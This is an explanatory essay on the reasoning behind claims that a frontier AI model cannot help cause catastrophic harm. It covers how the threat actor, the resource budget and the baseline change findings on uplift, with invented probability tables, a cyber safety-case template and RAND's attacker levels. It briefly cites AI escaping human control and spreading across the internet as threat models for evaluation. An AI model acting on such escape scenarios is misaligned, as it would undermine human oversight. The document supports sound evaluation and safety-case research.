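# Threat actor, resources and baseline in claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

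## What does it mean to claim that an AI model cannot help cause serious harm?

An inability claim is a claim that an AI model lacks the capability to cause a given serious harm, or to help someone cause it, even with its safeguards switched off. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models rely on such claims when they decide whether to release a model. The harms are large-scale, such as attacks on the computers that run power or water supply, chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The evidence usually comes from tests in which evaluators give the model tasks that resemble parts of the harm. If the model does badly, the developer concludes that release is safe enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this as the argument people implicitly make whenever they use capability evaluations to show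 that a system is safe.

### Safety cases and the inability argument

Researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering to make such arguments explicit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965; transport, petrochemicals and defence adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Its example objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly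 that it is safe.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four families and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The robber will not steal the diamond because he is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure (deference). An inability argument does not rely on control or trustworthiness, so it has to show that "AI systems are not capable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting". The paper says the argument should hold even if someone ran the model on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power, or if the developer published the model for anyone to download and modify.

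Nobody can directly test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, since the test would be an attempt to cause one. Evaluators therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. One example in *Safety Cases* is whether an AI system can, by itself, open an account on an online marketplace for small jobs. This stands in for a system that makes enough money to keep itself running and spreads across the internet.

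The full argument has six steps. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, works out how users or the AI systems themselves could bring about the harm if nothing restricted them. The team designs proxy tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could complete. The model fails these tasks, even after evaluators train it further on demonstrations of success. That further training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has. The model will keep failing for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or other people modify it. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding strategies.

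Only the failure on the proxy tasks is a test result; the rest of the argument is judgement. Clymer and colleagues write that to compare the red team with malicious humans, a developer must work out who those people might be, what resources they probably have and how motivated they are. The argument therefore depends on assumptions about attackers, even though the definition doesn't mention any people. It also depends on a comparison with a world without the model, because Clymer and colleagues say an AI system "causes" a catastrophe only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. If the attackers would probably have succeeded anyway, the system has not caused the catastrophe, however much it helped.

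Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases of this kind argue from a failure to find problems at release. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout design, and successful test flights are only one part of the safety case. The objection is a good one against a developer who relies on a single round of tests. Tests are still needed, however, because whoever must decide about a finished model has to know what it can do.

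Inability arguments also stop working once models become capable enough. Clymer and colleagues reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected early AI safety cases to rest on inability and later ones to need other arguments. By August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* had found that many of the recorded doubts about its own worked case would be fatal to an inability argument standing alone, and that there was a strong case for removing the inability branch. Smaller inability claims will probably remain part of other arguments. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

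### Three things "cannot" can mean

In August 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, randomly split eight of its staff into two teams of four and had both try to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had to rely on the internet and its own knowledge. The task in *Project Fetch* (2025) was harmless, but the study involves the same three assumptions as a claim about dangerous assistance: who is using the model, what resources they have, and what they could do without it.

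The first is the actor, called the threat actor in a safety case. This is the person, group or state that the developer imagines trying to cause the harm, described by skill, size and intent. In the warehouse, it was a team of four researchers and engineers without much experience with robots. The resource budget is the time, money, equipment, computing and number of attempts the actor has, which in the warehouse meant one day, one robot and some laptops. The baseline is what the actor has without the model. Here, the team had the internet but not Claude. Uplift is the improvement from adding the model to the baseline.

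The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. Neither team completed the last task, which was to write a program that lets the robot find and retrieve the ball with nobody steering. Beforehand, the organisers had also tried Claude Opus 4.1, their best model at the time, on its own. It got stuck connecting to the robot, according to *Project Fetch*, the report on a second phase (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026).

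Suppose Anthropic had announced that week that Claude "cannot" program a robot dog to fetch. The claim would have been true if it meant that the model fails when working alone. It would also have been true if it meant that a person with the model fails, for this kind of person, this much time and the final task. This second reading is a claim of absolute inability, and its truth doesn't depend on what the person could have done without the model. The claim would have been false if it meant that a person does no better with the model than without it, because the team with Claude was twice as fast on the tasks both teams finished. This third reading is a no-uplift claim, which nobody can check without a baseline.

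Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment was very small, with two teams working for one day, and that the participants used Claude at work every day and felt its absence. People less familiar with AI would probably have shown a smaller gap. However, the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint about the connection, which if anything narrowed the gap. These limits matter little here, because the experiment is used only to show that the three readings can lead to different conclusions.

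Whether a model gives uplift and whether its user succeeds are separate questions. An expert who would have succeeded anyway may get no uplift, and the claim of no uplift is then true even though the harm happens. A team that fails with the model may still have got much further than it would have alone. In one robotics exercise, the team with Claude did not complete the last task, but by the end of the day its robot could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around. A pass-or-fail score on that task does not record this progress.

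The claim that a model fails when working alone is the easiest for evaluators to test, but it can be the last to stop being true. In the second phase, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, with a researcher only plugging in the laptop, typing the first prompt and approving its commands. It still could not control the ball well enough to push it home, though a colleague with more robotics experience than the original volunteers could. Ilie and colleagues describe a sequence they have also seen in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, people then help models, and finally the models do most of the work themselves. A developer who had tested only the model alone in August 2025 would have reported that it could not do the job, even though the developer's own staff were doing the job twice as fast with the model's help that month.

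### The cyber template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument about cyberattacks for a hypothetical AI system. The argument is a tree with a broad claim at the top. Each step down splits a claim into narrower ones or replaces it with a similar claim that is easier to measure, until the claims are specific enough for evidence to support them directly. Nearly every step needs a side-claim, an extra statement without which the lower claims would not establish the higher one.

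The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect evaluation results to a quantity of risk. The top claim is divided into two narrower claims. The first covers conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and is that the system would not uplift threat actors "in any realistic setting even absent safeguards", as worded in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025). The second is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks.

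The branch on novel attacks has little to do with inability. Its evidence is that the developer watches for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if one appears, and can take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues single out this branch for linking a claim directly to evidence without an argument. They seem right, since a plan to respond to a new kind of attack hardly proves that the system poses no risk of one. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that a developer cannot effectively withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

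The rest of the template follows the conventional branch, which is divided into risk models. Each risk model consists of a threat actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Developers need to examine at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

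The proxy tasks come next. In the worked example, they are two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The solver has to recover a hidden string of characters from a practice system, so a computer can score each attempt as a success or failure. Each suite has performance thresholds that correspond to different kinds of threat actor. To set these thresholds, evaluators need to know how those actors score without the AI system, ideally from experiments with real participants.

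At the bottom of the argument is the result that the AI system did not score higher than the baseline of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. The test in the example is automated, but a human evaluator may add prompts or adjust the software around the model. Much of the argument above this result depends on side-claims, and the template records some of the doubts that could defeat them.

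| Step | Side-claim on which it rests | Doubt in the template |
|---|---|---|
| From conventional attacks to risk models | The developer has picked the risk models that matter | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| From a risk model to proxy tasks and thresholds | A system that stays below the threshold is of no concern in the real world | Evaluators may choose tasks that the system does badly; combined scores may hide real ability |
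| From proxy tasks to forms of test | The forms of test cover the ways this actor could use the system | None recorded |
| From a form of test to a score | The evaluators got the system's full ability out of it | Other people may know better ways of enhancing the system, or hold better training data |

The more components an argument like this has, the more confident developers must be in each one. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-component fragment from an expanded version of the branch on novel attacks. They calculated that 95% confidence in its conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in every component, if all seven have to hold and are independent of one another (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). They doubt that developers can be that confident in a component that is a forecast. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in the whole argument should drop as scores approach the thresholds,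 because small errors in the tasks, the thresholds or the testing begin to matter.

### What "cannot uplift" means in the template

Goemans and colleagues define "cannot uplift" to mean that the system cannot raise a technical non-expert's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. A technical non-expert is someone, such as a data analyst or an engineer, who has technical skills but little or no knowledge of security.

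An invented example shows how the template's definition of uplift differs from the ordinary one. Suppose that, out of 100 challenges, the non-expert solves 10 unaided and 35 with the AI system, while the apprentice solves 40 unaided. In the robot-dog experiment, that would count as a very large uplift. Under the template's definition there is none, because 35 is less than 40. This definition is closest to absolute inability, because the test is whether the actor with the model reaches a bar, and the baseline only sets that bar. The template's own glossary is inconsistent, defining uplift as reaching a higher tier of threat actor but describing human uplift studies as measuring an "increase in performance". Barrett and colleagues include this kind of inconsistency in their checklist for reviewers, with "uplift" as the example of a word whose meaning may shift between the upper and lower claims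 of one argument. Goemans and colleagues also concede that a ladder of skill leaves out attackers who stay at the same level but attack more often or on a larger scale.

A second gap arises because the definition is about a person who uses the system, while the result at the bottom of the tree is the system's own score. If the non-expert and the apprentice again score 10 and 40 unaided, and the system by itself solves 35 challenges, the result claim holds. But if six of the non-expert's ten solutions are to challenges that the system misses, the two of them together solve 41 and pass the apprentice, even without cooperating. An evaluator who steps in with prompts narrows this gap, though an evaluator is not a technical non-expert. The template allows experiments with human participants in addition to automated tests. It still needs the automated tests because a person with some technical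 skill could build an agent, a program in which the model takes many steps by itself, and the agent might do better than the person would by chatting with the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also raises the unresolved concern that a model may succeed by strategies no human uses, in which case a comparison with human skill levels may understate the risk.

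The template tests a much narrower claim than Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases*, which covers what the system can do on its own initiative or in anyone's hands. The tested claim covers only what one kind of person can do with the system against one kind of target, which makes it far easier to check. But a claim near the top of the template's tree still includes the words "in any realistic setting", and the test score supports that claim only on the assumption that results for the easiest risk models also hold for the harder ones.

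Of the three assumptions in the warehouse example, the template states the actor most plainly, in the risk model itself. The resource budget is in the glossary, which gives both the technical non-expert and the apprentice up to $1,000 and several weeks for the operation, so the two differ only in skill. The definition of a realistic setting mentions computing separately, without giving an amount. How hard evaluators must work to bring out the system's abilities also depends on the actor.

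Of the three, the baseline is the least settled. To illustrate how evaluators should set the thresholds, Goemans and colleagues imagine a non-expert and an apprentice "relying solely on internet search", but their glossary gives both access to commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools. The apprentice's score is the bar, and an apprentice with an AI model will presumably score higher than one with only a search engine. A system that scores between the two would fail the test if the template means an apprentice with only internet search, and pass if it means one who also has AI.

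## How can one model be found both to give uplift and to give none?

Changing the actor or budget can reverse a result as easily as changing the baseline, and two probabilities are enough to show how. For a fixed kind of actor, resource budget and task, p₀ is the actor's chance of success with the baseline alone, and p₁ is the chance with the model as well. If p₀ is 2% and p₁ is 14%, about 2 of every 100 such people who try would succeed without the model, and about 14 would succeed with it.

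In these terms, absolute inability means that p₁ is below some limit. No uplift means that the difference p₁ − p₀ or the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀ is below some limit. A limit set before the results are known is a decision rule, and without one, "no material uplift" could describe almost any result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down for planning to measure "material uplift" in controlled trials without ever stating how much uplift was material.

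Organisations disagree on what "uplift" compares. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a US research institute, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The AI Security Institute uses the word for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve p₀.

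### Four cases and three rules

The table below uses invented numbers, with the same task and model in every row. Under the first rule, the model gives uplift if it raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points. Under the second, it gives uplift if it at least doubles that chance. Under the third, there is absolute inability if p₁ is under 5%.

| Actor, budget and baseline | p₀ | p₁ | Rise of 10 points? | Doubling? | p₁ under 5%? |
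|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, one week, internet search | 0.1% | 1% | No (0.9 points) | Yes (10 times) | Yes |
| Novice, six months, internet search | 2% | 14% | Yes (12 points) | Yes (7 times) | No |
| Expert, six months, internet search | 60% | 66% | No (6 points) | No (1.1 times) | No |
| Novice, six months, internet search and an earlier AI model | 12% | 14% | No (2 points) | No (1.2 times) | No |

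The novice with six months and internet search gets uplift under both rules, and each of the other rows changes only one thing about that case. When the budget is cut to one week, the rise falls far below 10 points and absolute inability becomes true, but the chance still more than doubles. Replacing the novice with an expert, or adding an earlier AI model to the novice's baseline, removes the uplift under both rules and leaves absolute inability false. Adding the earlier model doesn't affect absolute inability because p₁ stays the same, assuming a novice who has the new model gains nothing from keeping the old one.

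From the same test, a developer could truthfully announce that the model makes a novice with one week ten times as likely to succeed, or that such a novice cannot do the task even with the model. The expert gets no uplift by either rule but is by far the most likely to succeed. If the baseline includes the earlier AI model, the new one adds only 2 points, although a series of such small gains could add up to a large uplift for a novice.

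Since p₀ cannot be below zero, the rise cannot be larger than p₁, so showing that p₁ is under 5% also shows that the rise is under 10 points, but not whether p₀ has doubled. Since p₁ cannot exceed 100%, the doubling rule always gives "no uplift" for an actor with a p₀ above 50%, and the 10-point rule always does for one with a p₀ above 90%, however good the model is. The two uplift rules require the same p₁ when p₀ is 10%. Doubling is easier than a 10-point rise for weaker actors and harder for stronger ones.

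### Difference or ratio?

Medical statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use the example of drugs that lower blood pressure to prevent strokes. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 patients with mildly raised pressure would have a stroke within five years, compared with about 200 in 1,000 with moderately raised pressure. The drugs multiply the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so they work equally well as measured by the risk ratio. But the risk difference is much larger in the second group, where the drugs prevent about 80 strokes per 1,000 patients, compared with about 6 in the first. Colnet and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors' willingness to treat depended on which of these measures they saw. Health authorities advise reporting both measures.

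The same problem arises in a study of AI assistance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that could be done at a computer. Its headline result is that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but the confidence interval around that figure is for an odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with the models, a rise of about 12 percentage points. These rounded figures give a ratio of accuracies of about 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9. The headline figure would therefore meet a decision rule of "at least four times", but the ratio of accuracies would not.

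For someone who wants to know how much harm a model adds, the difference is the better starting point, because extra harm depends on the number of extra successes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define uplift in this way. With safeguards switched off, which is the case that matters for an inability claim, their model comes to this:

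uplift = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from each success, and t is the time an actor puts in. The function f(t) describes how many actors give up early and how many keep going. The integral is the average rise in the chance of success, weighted by how long people actually persist. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains the curve for the world with it, presumably by mistake.)

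The number of attempts can matter more than any other factor. Suppose 1,000 of the table's one-week novices and 20 of its experts try. The model then adds 9 successes among the novices (1,000 × 0.9%) and about one among the experts (20 × 6%). By the 10-point rule neither group gets uplift, and the novices count as "unable" to do the task, although 10 of them would succeed with the model. If the harm is very large, a limit of 5% per person is far too high for a claim about everyone who might use the model.

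However, averaging over actors can hide the few who are much more likely to succeed. If nine novices in ten stop after a week and the tenth goes on for six months, the average p₁ is 2.3%, which is under the 5% limit, although the persistent one has a 14% chance. A claim that novices have a low chance of success can therefore be true on average but badly wrong about the novices who matter most. Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting a misuse attempt only after more than two weeks of work, and by assuming that novices never succeed with less. Their model therefore excludes novices who stop after a week.

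They also assume that the number of attempts stays fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them conservative. The fixed number of attempts seems especially doubtful, since a model that makes an attack look feasible may lead more people to try. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, let AI change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. All four contributed to the extra risk in their nine models of cyberattacks, and none was the main cause in all nine. Their figures come from estimates by experts and simulated experts, and they warn against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, their approach can represent a case that p₀ and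 p₁ miss, in which each attacker's chance of success hardly changes but many more people attack.

The ratio is also useful as an early warning. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points, but another tenfold rise with the next model would make the chance 10%.

A third measure of help favours low or high baselines less strongly. Colnet and colleagues explain it with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. The game kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have survived the trial, so it raises the death rate by (1 − p₀) ÷ 6, where p₀ is the death rate without the game. In a group where nearly everyone is dying anyway, that increase shrinks towards zero, although the game still kills one in six of the would-be survivors. For a model, the matching measure is the share of an actor's failures that it turns into successes, or (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀). In the invented table, this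 is about 12% for the six-month novice with internet search and 15% for the expert. The expert therefore gets slightly more help than the novice by this measure, but much less by the other two.

### Which findings carry over to another actor or budget?

Nobody can test every combination of actor, budget, baseline and task, so developers have to infer the untested results from the tested ones. Absolute inability with a larger budget implies absolute inability with a smaller one. If an actor with six months and the model has less than a 5% chance, the same actor with one week must also have less than 5%, because anyone with six months could stop after a week. But a low chance with a small budget doesn't imply a low chance with a larger one. The novice in the table goes from 1% in a week to 14% in six months. Repetition alone can push the chance above 5%. If each try has an independent 1% chance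 of success, the chance that at least one of six tries succeeds is almost 6% (1 − 0.99⁶). Skill should work the same way as budget, so if experts fail with the model, novices should fail too.

One assumption behind this reasoning is that the larger budget is larger in every respect, since six months with a laptop is not clearly more than one week with a data centre. Another is that extra time and skill never do harm. In most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, the scores of novices with AI improved as they kept working, but in one set they fell slightly. Experts can do worse with AI than without it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which AI slowed software developers down by 20% while they believed that it had sped them up by 20%. So p₁ can be below p₀ even though people are free to ignore a tool that doesn't help, because they may not realise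 that it isn't helping.

The inference from experts to novices also overlooks that someone can know little biology and still be very good at getting work out of AI models. On most of the benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using models, so the novices were missing much of the available help. A more practised user might do far better. A test in which biologists fail with a model would therefore not show what such a user could do, unless the evaluators had brought out the model's full ability for the biologists too.

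No-uplift findings are harder to carry over, because the difference between p₁ and p₀ can rise and then fall as actors become more capable. The reason is easiest to see if an attack has several steps and every step must succeed, as in Murray and colleagues' models, where the chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of its steps. Suppose there are two steps, planning and carrying out, and the model helps only with planning. These numbers too are invented:

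| Actor | Planning, without and with the model | Carrying out | p₀ | p₁ | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% and 80% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| Someone with some training | 20% and 80% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Expert | 90% and 95% | 90% | 81% | 85.5% | 4.5 points |

The model improves the novice's planning the most, but the novice still fails at the other step. The expert could already plan. The person in the middle has the practical skill but lacks the planning ability the model supplies, and so gains the most overall by far. If evaluators test only novices and experts, they will find no uplift by the 10-point rule in either group and miss the 30-point rise for the person in the middle. A larger budget can have the same effect as more skill. More time may at first let a novice use the model's advice, but after enough years the novice will be an expert who barely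 needs it.

It is still unclear how real people's gains vary with skill. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of learning, people with very little prior knowledge gained no obvious advantage from an AI model, while those who knew more may have been better able to use it. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) reports that in earlier research on programming, experience helped people benefit from AI in some studies, made no significant difference in others and went with worse results in others still. Murray and colleagues found no uniform pattern by level of attacker either. A shorter version of Zhang and colleagues' study would probably have found less uplift, because the scores of the group without AI barely changed during the work while the AI group's mostly rose. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* raises the possibility that AI narrows the gap between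 novices and experts when time is short and widens it when time is unlimited. None of these studies involved people trying to do harm, but they make it hard to defend a general rule that uplift rises or falls with skill.

The cyber template relies on such a rule when it treats a system that cannot help with the easiest risk models as unlikely to help with harder ones. At least for absolute inability, this inference is reasonable if the actor stays the same and the target becomes harder, since p₁ should then fall. The inference is much weaker if the harder risk model also has a more skilled actor, because a system that is useless to a technical non-expert attacking a power company may still supply the one step a professional team is missing.

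The baseline is the easiest of the three assumptions to reason about. If the model gives no uplift over internet search, it gives none over internet search plus an earlier AI model, because a higher p₀ with the same p₁ makes both the difference and the ratio smaller. This inference fails if the old and new tools work better together than the new one does alone, because p₁ then rises too. The reverse inference doesn't hold, since a model that gives no uplift over the stronger baseline may still give some over the weaker one, as the novice with 12% and 14% shows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter about all such inferences. It treats a single study as evidence about one specific configuration, and asks researchers to state which population, task and setting they mean and what further evidence they would need to extend the result.

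### A proposed standard measure

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want the field to adopt a single measure, harmful capability uplift. They define it as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They calculate it as a ratio, U, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. For a task that people either complete or don't, U is p₁ ÷ p₀. The baseline consists of public documents, search engines and ordinary software, and the definition doesn't mention earlier AI models. With those models excluded, the table's six-month novice has a U of 7, but the new model gives a U of only 1.2 if the novice already has the earlier one.

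Vaccaro and colleagues choose a ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare studies that measured different things. The lack of units helps less than it seems to, because U depends on what one measures. In the robot-dog experiment, U is about 1.2 for finished tasks and about 2 for speed on the programming tasks. U also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. A model that raises a score from 90% to 95% has a U of 1.06 but also halves the errors.

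The ratio is undefined when nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues write this case as U = ∞ and treat it as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. In principle this makes sense, because the model lets people do something they could not do at all before. But in a small study, a score of zero may be due to chance. Suppose the true chance of success is 2% without the model and 14% with it, as for the six-month novice, and each group has ten people. There is an 82% chance that nobody succeeds without the model, and a 78% chance that somebody succeeds with it. Nearly two in three such studies would therefore report infinite uplift when the true ratio is 7. An infinite U also hides how large p₁ is, and a rise from zero to one in a million is surely less urgent than a rise from 20% to 60%.

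Their proposed experiment has three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. They define a second ratio for this, the performance of people with the model divided by the better of the other two results. On one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.253 and the best model alone scored 0.492, so the ratio is about 0.5. Novices scored higher with AI than without it, but they would have scored higher still by submitting the model's answers.

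Whether a model is found to give uplift also depends on where the limit is set. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry safety researchers. They offer it for planning how many participants a study needs, and they don't defend it as a threshold for release. The highest U in their review of earlier studies is 2.5, for people who drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons with the help of Claude Opus 4. A developer with a limit of 5 would have called that result no uplift, but Zhang and colleagues report that uplift in trials of this kind was one reason why Anthropic put the model under stricter safeguards. The one-week novice, with a U of 10 and a 1% chance of success, would be well over the same limit.

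Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. This takes many more people than most evaluators have recruited. By the usual approximation, detecting a rise from 2% to 14% would take about 125 people in each group, and detecting the one-week novice's rise from 0.1% to 1% would take about 1,750. The groups had 8 to 25 people in the studies they reviewed that compared separate groups of individuals and reported group sizes. Evaluators can use fewer people if they give graded scores instead of counting successes, but the ratio between two groups' scores doesn't show how many times more likely one group is to succeed.

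With ten people per group, a study would almost always find "no significant difference" even if the true chances were 2% and 14%, so a null result from a small trial is very weak evidence of no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues instead ask for an equivalence test, in which researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter and may claim no uplift only if the data rule out an effect that large. Under the 10-point rule, the whole range of effects consistent with the data would have to lie below 10 points. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case requires.

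Even researchers who agree on the actor, the budget, the baseline and the size of effect can disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Vaccaro and colleagues use the conventional significance level of 0.05, which accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and they want lenient corrections when a study tests many things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the level at 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, to guard against findings that later prove false. A trial with a p-value of 0.02 would count as evidence of uplift under the first standard but not the second.

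## Whose ability is being tested, a novice's, an expert's or a state's?

The invented tables described a novice or an expert by little more than a pair of probabilities. Real attackers differ in skill, money, how many people work together, how long they keep going, and what access they have to the target, equipment and secret information. These strengths often come together. An intelligence agency, for example, has more of all of them than a hobbyist. People who classify attackers therefore tend to rank them on a single scale.

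### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and several later works borrow this scale. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions of the five levels and applies them to the theft of research know-how.

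| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers |
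| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target; or an insider with access but far fewer resources | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
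| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, not organisations, so "a state" does not correspond to a single level. According to the definitions, the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

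RAND built the scale to help companies match their defences to their attackers. Experts judged how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights would be at each level, and RAND used their scores to define five corresponding security levels. Because the scale is meant for planning defences, OC3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees, who take a similar investment to defend against. The two are very different for an inability claim, because a gang can already hack but has no access to the target, while an employee may have access but not know how to hack. A model that is good at writing attack code might therefore help the employee a great deal while adding little to what the gang can already do.

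The definitions also leave out which AI tools the attackers already have, so they supply an actor and a budget but no baseline. Because they cover only information security, a virologist who knows nothing about computers has no place on the scale.

Goemans and colleagues adapted the scale for their cyber template. Their seven tiers are the non-technical novice, the technical non-expert, the apprentice, the practitioner, the expert, the moderately resourced state and the well-resourced state. They equate the lowest tier with OC1, but their novice has no security expertise and several weeks, whereas RAND's OC1 attacker has some professional expertise and several days. Two safety documents could therefore use "OC1" for different kinds of attacker. Their glossary gives everyone from the novice to the practitioner up to $1,000 and a moderately resourced state between $1 million and $10 million,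 but doesn't define the expert. It is unclear which tier would include a gang of ten with $1 million.

RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies, and advises readers to pick the level that fits best and adjust it. The simplification matters most for actors who have a lot of one resource and little of another. A student who works alone on an attack for three years has the time of an OC5 operation but the staff and budget of an OC1 operation.

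### Is it enough to test the easiest harms?

No developer can test an AI model with every kind of threat actor, from novices to states. As a shortcut, the cyber template treats an AI model that cannot help with the easiest risk models as unlikely to help with harder ones.

There is a good case for inferring from novice-level tests that a model would not help experts or states either. Difficult attacks usually include the skills that simple ones need, and a model that cannot find a well-known flaw in a small program is unlikely to find an unknown one in a hardened network. Beginners also have the most to learn, so they should benefit if the model can teach anything useful. The tests are also practical, because beginners are easy to recruit and Goemans and colleagues think that limited elicitation may be enough when the threat actor is unsophisticated. The inference seems sound for a model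 that fails nearly all the basic tasks even after thorough elicitation.

A novice can fail with a model that is quite good at the task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, points out that people with expertise can ask targeted questions, notice when an answer is wrong and fit good suggestions into work they already understand. Novices often lack these skills. In the trial, participants who used the models more did not do better. That would be expected if the novices could not tell good advice from bad, but the evidence is weak because people who were struggling may have turned to the models more often.

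Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a beginner needs ten pieces of advice, cannot check any of them, and fails if one is wrong. An expert is stuck on a single point, can ask three times, and will recognise the right answer on seeing it. If the answers are independent, their chances of getting what they need from the model are:

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Beginner: ten right in a row | Expert: at least one right in three |
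|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 11% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 60% | 99.99% |

A model that is right half the time is already very useful to an expert but nearly useless to a novice. As models improve, experts get most of the benefit some time before novices get much. If real gains develop this way, novice uplift is a late sign of danger, and a developer who waits for it may first release several models that help experts.

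Not all past attackers have been beginners. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training working on its weapons programmes. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

### How much do numbers matter?

One reply is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a tiny rise in each novice's chance of success can matter if enough of them try.

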